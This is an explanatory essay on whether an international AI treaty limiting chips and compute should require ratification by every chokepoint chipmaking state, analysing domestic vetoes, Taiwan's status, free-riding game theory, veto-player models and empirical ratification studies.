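# When Every Chipmaking State Must Ratify: Domestic Vetoes and the Entry into Force of an AI Treaty

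## What would it mean for a treaty to need every chipmaking state?

An international AI treaty binds governments to rules on artificial intelligence. One such treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit chips or computing power. Researchers and some politicians want a stronger treaty, which might cap the computing power used to train a single model or require inspections of large data centres.

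A treaty binds no one until it enters into force, and its entry-into-force clause specifies whose consent is needed first. The drafters of a strong AI treaty could require ratification by every chokepoint state, meaning every state whose firms control a step in making advanced chips that others cannot soon replace. They might want this because a limit on AI computing can be evaded if one major supplier stays outside the treaty. But each of these states has its own legislature and party disputes, and a failed vote in any one of them would keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere.

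### From negotiation to entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the standard rules for making treaties. Delegations first negotiate a text and adopt it. At a large conference, adoption requires a two-thirds vote unless the delegations choose another rule. Governments then sign. Signing a major treaty does not yet amount to consent to be bound, but until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

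The next step is domestic approval, usually by a vote in the legislature. Ratification is a separate act by the executive, though newspapers often say that a parliament has "ratified" a treaty. After the vote, the head of state or government signs an instrument of ratification and deposits it with the treaty's depositary, commonly the UN Secretary-General or one of the governments. Years can pass between the two steps. The US Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in February 1986, but the United States did not deposit its instrument until November 1988, after Congress had passed the law needed to carry out the convention. An executive that has lost interest can also choose not to ratify a treaty that the legislature has approved.

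Entry into force is the last step, often 30 to 90 days after the final required deposit. The Vienna Convention lets the drafters decide what triggers it. If they specify nothing, the treaty enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented. Unanimity is therefore the legal default, and most large treaties include a clause to avoid it.

A treaty's entry-into-force clause can take two forms. A threshold rule sets a number or a share. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55 percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, and it reached both figures within a year of its adoption. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's own members. An all-must-ratify rule names particular states and requires each of them to ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states and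 is still not in force.

Suppose five chokepoint states negotiate a treaty, and four deposit their ratifications but the fifth does not. If the entry-into-force clause requires ratification by any four of the five, the treaty takes effect among those four. The fifth stays outside, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If the clause requires all five, the fifth state's refusal keeps the treaty from taking effect for anyone, however many other countries ratify.

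### The likely list

Five governments would appear on almost any list.

- The United States is home to the firms that design most AI chips and to the main suppliers of chip-design software; Nvidia alone had revenue of about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.
- The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and which helped bring the company sales of about €33 billion in 2025.
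- Japanese firms make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, and Tokyo Electron, with sales of about ¥2.4 trillion in the year to March 2025, sells roughly nine-tenths of the machines that apply it.
- South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung produced about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.
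- Taiwan's TSMC took about 70 percent of worldwide contract-chipmaking revenue in 2025 and fabricates nearly all the leading AI processors.

Some of these states have a stronger hold on the supply chain than others. No other company sells what ASML sells. High-bandwidth memory has a third large producer, the American company Micron, so a treaty could perhaps survive a South Korean refusal if Micron had years to expand. Germany has a good claim to be included, because ASML's machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss. Where to draw the line for "cannot soon replace" is a matter of judgement, and it determines how many legislatures must approve the treaty.

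China fits the definition badly. Its firms refine most of the world's gallium and rare earths, but its advanced chipmaking still depends on foreign tools. Negotiators might well add it to the list anyway because it is the second AI power, a reason that has little to do with supply chains.

### Who can block approval at home

| State | Who must approve | Votes needed | Party balance |
|---|---|---|---|
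| United States | Senate; or both houses of Congress by ordinary law | Two-thirds of senators present; or a majority in each house, with 60 Senate votes normally needed to end debate | From 3 January 2027: Senate 56 Democrats and allied independents, 44 Republicans; House at least 260 Democrats of 435 |
| Netherlands | Both chambers of the States General | Majority in each; 30 days' silence also counts, unless a fifth of either chamber asks for a vote | The D66, VVD and CDA cabinet began in February 2026 with 66 of 150 lower-house seats and under a third of the Senate's 75 |
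| Japan | Both houses of the Diet | Majority in each, but the lower house prevails if the upper house refuses or takes no vote within 30 days | Lower house, February 2026 election: Liberal Democrats 316 of 465. Upper house: they and their partner Ishin won about 120 of 248 seats over the last two elections |
| South Korea | National Assembly | Majority of members present | April 2024 election: the Democratic Party, now also the president's party, 175 of 300 with its satellite list |
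| Taiwan | Legislative Yuan | Majority | January 2024 election: Kuomintang 52, Democratic Progressive Party (the president's) 51, Taiwan People's Party 8, independents 2 |

The American hurdle is the highest. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans in November, the most in almost 70 years according to Newsday's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). That gave them a 56–44 majority, according to The National's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska to secure 56-44 Senate majority for Democrats* (2026). With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so any 34 senators could block it. Even if every Democrat supported the treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes.

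The other American route is the congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves as it would any law. NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, passed the Senate this way in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. Other governments would see no difference, since in both cases the president ratifies and the United States is bound. For an AI agreement, the Senate target would fall from 67 votes to 60, and Democrats would need four Republicans instead of 11, but the House would also have to approve it. The House seems unlikely to block an agreement now, since Democrats held at least 258 seats by 22 November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and have won a few more since. A House elected in 2028 could be much less favourable. There is also a dispute about which subjects Congress may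 handle this way, and an AI treaty would have features of both trade agreements, which usually take this route, and arms control agreements, which usually go to the Senate as treaties. Congress did, however, approve the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles by joint resolution.

Under either route, the president must submit the agreement and then ratify it. Congress cannot deposit an instrument of ratification on the president's behalf.

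Ratification is easier elsewhere, though harder in the Netherlands than in Japan. The Dutch cabinet's parties hold 66 seats in the lower house, so they need at least ten opposition votes there if every member attends. They also need a different set of partners in the Senate, which provincial councillors will next elect in 2027. If the treaty covered trade or export controls, where the European Union holds much of the power, the EU might have to join as well. In Japan, the upper house can delay a treaty by only a month, so the Liberal Democrats' lower-house majority is enough. South Korea's president and assembly majority come from the same party. By-elections have moved a few seats since 2024, but the constitution requires only an ordinary majority.

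Taiwan's government is divided. President Lai Ching-te's party has 51 of the legislature's 113 seats, and the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party can together outvote it.

These balances will not last long. In 2028 Taiwan votes in January, South Korea elects its assembly in April, Japan elects half of its upper house in the summer, and the United States elects a president in November. If a treaty were signed in 2027, four of the five legislatures could easily have different members before the last state ratified it.

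### Taiwan's consent

Taiwan adds a legal problem that its legislature cannot solve. The United Nations has treated Beijing as the only representative of China since 1971, and the UN Secretary-General does not accept treaty instruments from Taipei. Most governments that might serve as depositary do not recognise Taiwan as a state either. If the treaty required Taiwan to ratify, the depositary would probably be unable to accept its ratification.

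Drafters have worked around this before. The 2000 convention on tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific has an annex for "fishing entities", a phrase that negotiators chose with Taiwan in mind. Such an entity can agree to be bound by the convention's regime by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, but only after the convention has entered into force. The same provision in an AI treaty would let Taiwan take part, but Taiwan's consent would not count towards bringing the treaty into force.

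Another option is an agreement between the unofficial offices that Washington and Taipei keep in place of embassies. These offices signed a trade agreement in June 2023. The Legislative Yuan and Congress both approved it that summer, and the US president signed the approval law in August. An AI treaty's entry-into-force rule could count a similar side agreement as the missing ratification. A third model is the 1971 agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which the agency still inspects Taiwan's reactors.

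Any of these could work in principle, but if China were to be a party, Beijing would have to tolerate the one chosen, and it objects to wording that implies Taiwan is a state. The formula for Taiwan's consent might therefore give Beijing a veto, even though it controls none of the five steps.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty of this kind exists, signed or unsigned. The US-led Pax Silica declaration on chip supply chains, from December 2025, is political and needs no ratification. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most to any limit on advanced AI, have reached only informal understandings.

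The first set came from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. AI is the seventh item on China's official list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the American account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two presidents also agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's list refers only to "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but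 cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The second understanding, which concerns weapons, followed a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

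No legislature had to approve any of this, which is partly why it could happen within weeks and also why it is fragile. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi at the opening of their Shenzhen meeting that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An understanding between two leaders can lapse when either one leaves office or changes his mind, whereas ratification is meant to bind their successors too.

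Trump has also shown little interest in a binding agreement. At the same Shenzhen talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An American president who rejects global AI rules can stop a treaty before it reaches the Senate, which has nothing to vote on without a presidential signature.

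Chips remain a source of friction between the US and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to build a domestic supply, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

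## Why would negotiators require every one of them?

Drafters would give every chokepoint state a veto only if they feared something worse: a treaty in force with an important supplier outside it.

Suppose a treaty limited sales of high-bandwidth memory and South Korea did not join. Micron would have to turn some buyers away, and SK hynix and Samsung could take the orders. Economists call this leakage. Governments had the same worry about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They feared that when members cut production, factories elsewhere might make up the difference (Barrett, 2000, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an AI version, the "compute haven", a country that undercuts its neighbours' safety rules much as a tax haven undercuts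 their taxes.

An outsider can also gain without selling anything. If limits on very large training runs make a disaster less likely, people everywhere are safer, including in countries whose own firms carry on as before. Those countries are free riding, because they share the benefit while the members' chipmakers lose orders and their AI companies lose ground to rivals abroad. Barrett told Inside Climate News in 2021 that governments facing a similar choice over emissions want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute" (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

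An all-must-ratify rule offers a strong form of that assurance. A legislator in Seoul or The Hague can vote yes knowing that the treaty won't bind their country until Washington and the others have ratified too. Some evidence suggests that legislators think this way. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), an undergraduate paper, cites a 2009 report by Rebecca Johnson for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that officials in ratification debates often look at the entry-into-force threshold to decide whether a treaty is worth joining. Small states may also like demanding clauses because a state whose ratification is indispensable has more weight in the talks. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power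 tended to favour large membership requirements.

### How the rule removes the gain from staying out

No world government can force a state to join a treaty, so economists ask whether a treaty would be stable without outside enforcement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the usual test, which a coalition passes if no member could do better by leaving and no outsider could do better by joining. Coalitions that pass tend to be small because states gain so much from free riding.

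McEvoy's *Not It* uses a simple game that suits five states. Each state that takes part gives every state, including those that stay out, a benefit *b*, and bears a cost *c* itself. A state that acts alone loses, because *b* is less than *c*, but every state gains if they all act, because *c* is less than *b* times the number of states. The table uses illustrative values of 3 for *b* and 7 for *c*. Each cell shows what one state gets if it ratifies and what it gets if it stays out, compared with having no treaty.

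| Other states that ratify | No minimum: ratify / stay out | Any three of five: ratify / stay out | All five required: ratify / stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 0 |
| 3 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | −1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0 | −4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With no minimum number of ratifications, staying out always pays 4 more than ratifying, so nobody ratifies and everyone gets 0, although all five would get 8 each if they ratified together. A three-state threshold does better. Once two others have ratified, a third state chooses between 2 and 0, so it joins, and none of the three then wants to leave. But the remaining two states get 9 each by staying out, so they have no reason to join. When the clause requires all five, every state is pivotal, meaning that the treaty fails without it. If the other four have ratified, the last state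 chooses between 8 and 0, and it never gains by refusing, however many others ratify.

McEvoy also tested partial thresholds on students in groups of ten, who watched each other's decisions in real time. When three members were enough, a coalition formed in 96 percent of rounds. When the coalition needed six and free riding was relatively more profitable, the rate fell to 62 percent, and in most rounds the first person to decide opted out. All the failures happened because too many people refused a deal that would have left them better off. The experiment shows a problem with partial thresholds, but it did not test a requirement that everyone join, since no group needed all ten members.

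Economists worked out the theory of these clauses mainly for climate treaties. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, simulated countries that gain different amounts from a treaty and found that the best ratification threshold was fairly robust to changes in circumstances. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why governments would accept such a constraint. In their game, countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Only some countries sign, but even those that do not intend to sign agree to the minimum, presumably because it commits the others. According to Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, the same paper shows that a coalition of all countries is stable if the treaty requires all of them.

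### What the payoff table leaves out

The argument depends mainly on the zeros in the last column, which assume that four willing states would give up after the fifth refused. But the four could sign a new treaty among themselves and get 5 each, and the state that refused would then get 12 instead of 8. If it expects this, it still has a reason to stay out. Kohnz replies that coalitions without such a clause are very small in theory, so a failed treaty leaves little cooperation behind. That is more convincing for a climate treaty among 150 countries than for four governments that already coordinate export controls. Barrett notes that governments do renegotiate treaties, and that with three or more countries this possibility can make full cooperation unsustainable.

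The table also gives every state the same stake, but in Kohnz's model countries differ in how much they gain from polluting, and each learns its own gain only after the negotiations. If even the country that gains most from its own emissions gains less than the total harm they do to all countries, requiring everyone is generally best. If it gains more than that, no clause will get it to join, and the best requirement is the smallest one that still brings in the willing countries.

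The threat of failure is weaker still when some countries would hold back even without a treaty. In Kohnz's model, each country that pollutes does one unit of damage to every country. If there are five countries and all would pollute without a treaty, a country will ratify as long as its private gain from polluting is no more than 5. If each of the others has an even chance of holding back anyway, the limit falls to 3, because a failed treaty would do less damage. Chip export controls are this kind of restraint. A government that expects the Dutch to keep their best lithography machines out of China with or without a treaty has less to lose by refusing to ratify.

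Finally, in the table, every government that wants to ratify does so. Most of the coalition literature makes the same assumption by treating each country as a single decision-maker. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, drop it and add a pivotal voter at home whose preferences the negotiators do not know for certain. Governments still have an incentive to ratify, since any chance of 8 is better than a certain 0. The treaty is worth less, though, because one lost vote now deprives all five states of their gains, even if all five governments were in favour. Kohnz notes that a higher quota means more restraint if the agreement comes into force but a greater risk that it never does.

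Measures under the Antarctic Treaty take effect only when all the states entitled to take part in the decision have approved them, which can leave a long gap between agreement and entry into force. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) lists three measures that the parties adopted by consensus but that are not in force. They cover insurance for tourist expeditions (2004), liability for environmental damage (2005) and landings from passenger ships (2009).

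### Which states must take part, and which must be on the list

A treaty may not work without a state whose firms could undo its limits, but it can enter into force without that state unless the drafters require its ratification. They can write rules for Japanese firms' customers and press Japan to join without letting the Diet delay the treaty for everyone else.

The structure of the industry weakens the leakage argument for some of the five. Memory from SK hynix is of little use for AI without a processor, which TSMC makes with ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals. If four states restricted their own steps, the fifth could not keep producing forbidden AI chips alone for long. It could still sell its part to a country that was building the rest of the chain, or use chips and machines it already had. How much that matters depends on how quickly someone else could supply the missing step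 and whether other governments' export controls would cover the gap. The times in the next table are rough judgements.

| State | Time for others to replace its step | What existing export controls would cover if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than a decade for design software and leading chip designs together | Little, since Washington leads the present system |
| Netherlands | A decade or more for extreme-ultraviolet machines | Sales to China, as long as Dutch licensing continues |
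| Taiwan | Five years or more for most advanced production | Some sales, through American rules on chips made with American tools |
| South Korea | Three or four years, mainly through Micron | Much of the memory trade with China, through American rules of December 2024 |
| Japan | One to three years for photoresist, longer for coating machines | Many tool sales, through Japan's own controls of July 2023 |

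ASML needed about two decades to take extreme-ultraviolet lithography from research to volume production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so it took more than four years to copy a small part of its own capacity, even though it already knew how. The estimate for Japan is lower partly because of a 2019 dispute in which Japan tightened export licensing of photoresist and two other chip materials for South Korea. Korean firms found some other suppliers, and their factories kept running. This was a mild test of how well they could manage without Japanese supplies, because Japan went on granting licences.

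On these estimates, the case for requiring ratification is strongest for the United States. Its rules can partly make up for a refusal by one of the other four states, which could not do the same if it refused, and many of the data centres that a treaty would limit are on American soil. Taiwan comes next, but a depositary probably could not accept its ratification. The case for requiring Dutch ratification depends on whether the Netherlands would keep its controls without a treaty. South Korea and Japan would be valuable members, but the case for giving their legislatures a veto over everyone else is weaker.

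Export controls are an imperfect substitute, however. They mostly restrict sales to China and a few other countries, and they don't limit what American or allied companies train at home. They also change with the government in power, as Washington's licences for Nvidia's H200 show.

Another remedy for free riding is to punish outsiders. The Montreal Protocol threatened non-members with a ban on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, and Barrett credits that threat with keeping countries in. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states that met international safeguards could import large quantities of advanced chips. This should work on countries that buy chips. The threat is much less credible against a country that supplies them, because members would be cutting themselves off from chips they cannot soon replace, and Barrett argues that a sanction works only if those who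 impose it can bear the cost. Members may therefore need a supplier's consent at the outset, which is probably the best argument for an all-must-ratify rule.

### How long the hold on chips might last

Recent writers on AI governance treat the narrow supply chain as an unusual advantage. Belfield reports that each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Since those companies are in five allied countries, Belfield concludes that a chip agreement needs the active participation of only a small group. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that export controls keep AI chips in few places, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They allow that strong controls and good security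 could make an international agreement unnecessary for a time, because the United States could then govern advanced AI through its own laws.

It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. In September 2024, Belfield expected a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain to be "years if not decades away", citing decades of accumulated investment and the high margins that rivals have failed to compete away. Bessent said last month that China was probably many years behind, though he was defending his own government's policy. The controls also give China a reason to catch up, and Belfield lists smuggling and training methods that need fewer chips among the other likely responses. Scher and Thiergart are concerned about distributed training, in which many data centres, some with perhaps 5,000 chips each, work together on one model. Better algorithms and distributed training would both make the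 largest purchases of new chips matter less.

A slow ratification would use up some of this lead. The Kyoto Protocol took just over seven years to enter into force after its adoption in 1997, even though it needed 55 countries with a set share of emissions rather than every country on a list. In that time the supply chain could move while the treaty text stayed the same. South Korea, for example, might no longer dominate advanced memory but could still block the treaty.

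## How do domestic vetoes add up across countries?

How hard a treaty is to ratify depends on what each legislature wants, not just on how many must approve it. Adding a legislature that wants roughly the same treaty as the others makes ratification no harder, but a single party that is satisfied with the status quo can make it impossible. The political scientist George Tsebelis worked out in the 1990s how such vetoes combine within one country, and the same reasoning applies to a treaty that several countries must all approve.

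### What a veto player will accept

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is the policy that continues unless the veto players agree on a new one, which for AI chips is today's mix of national export controls. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.

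Suppose, for illustration, that policy varies only in the strictness of chip controls, from 0 (no controls) to 10 (a ban on selling advanced chips to anyone), and that the status quo is 2. A player whose ideal point, the policy it most wants, is 5 will accept any policy closer to 5 than the status quo is, which means anything between 2 and 8. In general, a player with ideal point *x* accepts the policies between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*. If policy has two dimensions, such as export controls and inspections, the player accepts the policies inside a circle that is centered on its ideal point and passes through the status quo.

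The win-set is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Whether it contains anything depends on the unanimity core, the set of policies from which any move makes at least one player worse off. When policies lie on a line, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest. If the status quo lies inside the core, the win-set is empty, because a move in either direction takes policy further from at least one player's ideal point.

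The distance between players therefore matters as well as their number. Ten players with ideal points between 5 and 8 would all accept a move from 2 to 6. Two players at 1 and 8 couldn't agree on any change from 2, because the first wants looser controls and the second wants stricter ones.

To count the veto players in a country, Tsebelis starts with the institutions whose consent the constitution requires. If a chamber has a stable majority, he counts the parties in that majority instead of the chamber. If it has none, he counts the chamber as a single player whose preferred policy lies near the centre of its members' positions. For example, in a parliament of five equal parties where any three can pass a law, many changes can beat the status quo. Once three of the parties form a lasting coalition, each of them has a veto, and far fewer changes can pass.

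The European Union, by contrast, reduced its members' vetoes with the Single European Act, signed in the mid-1980s. Until then, an informal understanding had given each government a veto in the Council of Ministers. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, which turned many veto players into one collective player. Tsebelis credits this change with hundreds of new laws and a single market within five years. Requiring every chipmaking state to ratify an AI treaty resembles the older arrangement.

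The choice of legal procedure can also change who holds a veto. When President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in the French parliament, he refused to sign the government's ordinances. The majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto. In the United States, choosing a congressional-executive agreement over a treaty would give the House a veto.

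### One overlap for five countries

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiations as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other and then each seeks approval at home. Putnam defines a state's win-set as all the agreements that would pass the domestic stage in a simple yes-or-no vote. All the states must approve the same text, so an amendment in one parliament counts as a rejection unless the other governments accept it. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap.

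A state's win-set consists of the agreements that all its veto players would accept. If every state must ratify, the treaty must be acceptable to every veto player in every state. The Dutch cabinet parties, the Japanese Liberal Democrats and the Republicans in the US Senate would in effect form a single group of veto players, regardless of country.

This example reduces each state to the domestic player that is hardest to please. Japan's is at 5 on the scale, the United States' at 6, Taiwan's at 7 and the Netherlands' at 8. All four want stricter controls than the status quo of 2. Japan's player wants the smallest change and rejects anything above 8, so the four could agree on any policy between 2 and 8. The next table adds South Korea's National Assembly.

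| Ideal point of the South Korean assembly | What it accepts | What all five accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 8, as before |
| 9 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 8, as before |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | Nothing but the status quo |

At 6, the assembly lies inside the other four players' unanimity core, which runs from 5 to 8. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed, because its veto changes nothing wherever the status quo lies. An assembly at 9 would make no difference either, but only because the status quo is 2. If the status quo were 8.5, the other four would want looser controls and the assembly would block them.

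Tsebelis proves this by contradiction, supposing that an absorbed player rejects a policy that all the others prefer to the status quo. A line drawn halfway between the policy and the status quo, at right angles to the path between them, would then have the other players' ideal points on the policy's side and the absorbed player's on the opposite side. But the core is the shape with the other players' ideal points at its corners. If all the corners are on one side of a straight line, so is everything inside the shape, including the absorbed player's ideal point, which contradicts the supposition.

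Some real vetoes may be absorbed in this way. The South Korean assembly's veto probably adds little to that of a president from its majority party. Absorption is less likely under Taiwan's divided government, because the president's party and the opposition may want quite different things.

With an assembly at 3, a treaty is still possible, but it would have to be weak. The assembly would reject anything stricter than 4, even though the other four states would accept up to 8. *Veto players and the design of preferential trade agreements* (Allee and Elsig, 2017) found a similar pattern in trade agreements, where veto players can be open to an agreement but strongly influence its content. A list of five states could therefore produce a treaty that enters into force and does little.

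*Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) models two governments negotiating over trade, with a legislature in one country that must approve the deal. When the legislature is more protectionist than its own government, it sometimes blocks a deal that both governments want. When it favors free trade more than its government does, it has no effect, because the government won't agree to anything it likes less than the status quo. If the model is applied to AI regulation instead of trade, a president who sees little need for regulation limits what can be agreed, and a Senate majority that wants a treaty makes no difference.

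Real negotiations usually involve several issues, which can create an overlap between the deals each country would ratify even when bargaining on a single scale has none. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to decontrol domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam argues that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for, and that the package let these minorities win policies they could not have won at home. The governments carried out nearly all of it.

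Tsebelis's model excludes trades of this kind by assuming that every player gives equal weight to every issue and that no player can pay another for its consent. Ganghof (2003) observes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that without these assumptions, almost nothing general would follow from the number of veto players, because even a large group could agree if its members cared about different things. Mansfield and colleagues note, however, that governments will pay no more than they gain from the agreement, and each new opponent adds to the total they must pay.

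### If nobody knows where the players stand

Hand-picked positions can be chosen to give any answer, so theorists also draw them at random. If *n* players and the status quo are placed on a line, independently and from the same distribution, some change suits everyone only when all the players are on the same side of the status quo. The status quo must then be the lowest or the highest of the *n* + 1 points. It is equally likely to hold any place in the order, so the chance that some change suits everyone is 2/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for three players and 1/3 for five.

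In half of these cases everyone wants looser controls, which doesn't help an AI treaty. The chance that everyone wants stricter ones is 1/(*n* + 1), or 1/6 for five players. The next table compares these results with a rule in which each player independently says yes with a probability of 80 percent. All the figures are illustrative, since no one has measured the real players' positions.

| Players | Some change suits everyone | Everyone wants stricter controls | All say yes, at an independent 80 percent each |
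|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 51% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

The second and fourth columns agree almost exactly up to five players and then diverge. With independent risks, each new player cuts the remaining chance by the same fraction, but with random positions that fraction shrinks with each player added. If the first four players are on the same side of the status quo, the fifth is too with probability 5/6, because their agreement suggests that the status quo is near one end of the line.

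The shared status quo keeps the odds up. If it sits in the middle of the range, each player is equally likely to be on either side, and the chance that all five are on the same side is only 1 in 16. If nine-tenths of the range lies above it, the chance that all five want stricter controls is about 59 percent. The figure of 1/3 is an average over all possible positions of the status quo. A treaty that replaces a policy almost everybody considers too weak has much better odds than one that replaces a reasonable compromise.

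Negotiating over more issues also makes agreement more likely. If the status quo stays in the middle and each of the five players is equally likely to lie in any direction from it, the chance that some package suits them all rises from 1 in 16 with one issue to 5 in 16 with two, even if each player cares equally about both.

These are the chances that an acceptable treaty exists. Negotiators must still find it and get it through each parliament. Mansfield and colleagues simulated the same process with 500 invented countries, each with one to six veto players at random positions. They paired every country with every other, more than 124,000 pairs in all, and drew a random status quo for each. Cooperation became less likely as the number of veto players rose. The result held when they changed the distribution of positions and when they let players within a country bribe one another.

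The five states have more than five veto players between them, because several have more than one. On a rough application of Tsebelis's rules, the Netherlands has at least four, the three cabinet parties and an opposition party whose votes they need. Taiwan has two, the president's party and one of the parties that could give it a majority. South Korea has one. Under the treaty route, the United States has at least two, Senate Democrats and Senate Republicans, because each could block a treaty. The president is a third unless the president's position is close to that of one of the parties. Japan has one or two, depending on whether the Liberal Democrats' partner Ishin counts. The total is between 10 and 12. If the players' positions were random, the chance that some change would suit all of them would be 15 to 18 percent, about half the chance with five players.

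The political constraints index, the measure of domestic vetoes that many statistical studies use, also assumes random positions. The management scholar Witold Henisz introduced it in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000). It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that one actor's change of mind is unlikely to change policy. According to a codebook from Wharton (2016), where Henisz taught, the index starts with the number of independent branches of government that have a veto. It then assumes that their preferences and the status quo are drawn uniformly at random along one line. Each further veto point raises the score by less than the last, much as each further player matters less in the formula above. The score is also higher when another party controls a chamber, especially if that party is united.

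The index needs no information about anyone's views on a particular treaty, which makes it convenient but is also a weakness. NBER's *Political Constraint Dataset (POLCON)* warns that the index rests on strong assumptions about each actor's veto power.

### What happened to real agreements

Mansfield and colleagues used Henisz's index to test whether veto players prevent trade agreements. Their data cover 194 countries from 1950 to 1999 and contain almost 340,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds that a pair would enter a new trade agreement in the following year. They also accounted for other influences, including democracy, trade, economic size, alliances, military disputes and distance.

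Raising one country's score from the average, about 0.18, to the highest in the sample, about 0.7, cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than half. Raising both countries' scores cut it by more than three-quarters, which amounts to about 14 fewer agreements between pairs of countries each year. These are large relative changes in a small probability, since only 0.7 percent of the observations record a new agreement.

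This test supports the claim that domestic vetoes make agreements rarer, but it can't show whether vetoes in different countries multiply. The model estimates a separate effect for each country, and when an event is this rare, separate effects in a logistic regression multiply automatically. The design would therefore not detect it if one country's veto players mostly absorbed the other's.

Bilateral investment treaties come closer to this question, because both parties must ratify each one. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied 2,595 of them from 1959 to 2007, involving 176 states. They analyzed the months between signature and entry into force with a hazard model, which estimates the chance at each point in time that a treaty still waiting will enter into force. They scored legal hurdles from 0, where no legislative vote is needed, to 3, where at least one chamber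 must approve by a supermajority. Each treaty received the score of the party with the higher hurdle, on the assumption that the slower state sets the date.

Treaties took longer to enter into force when domestic hurdles were higher. A hurdle score one standard deviation above the average cut the rate of entry into force by more than a quarter. The model predicted that almost every treaty would be in force within five years when neither country needed a legislative vote, but only about half would be when the stricter country required a majority in both chambers.

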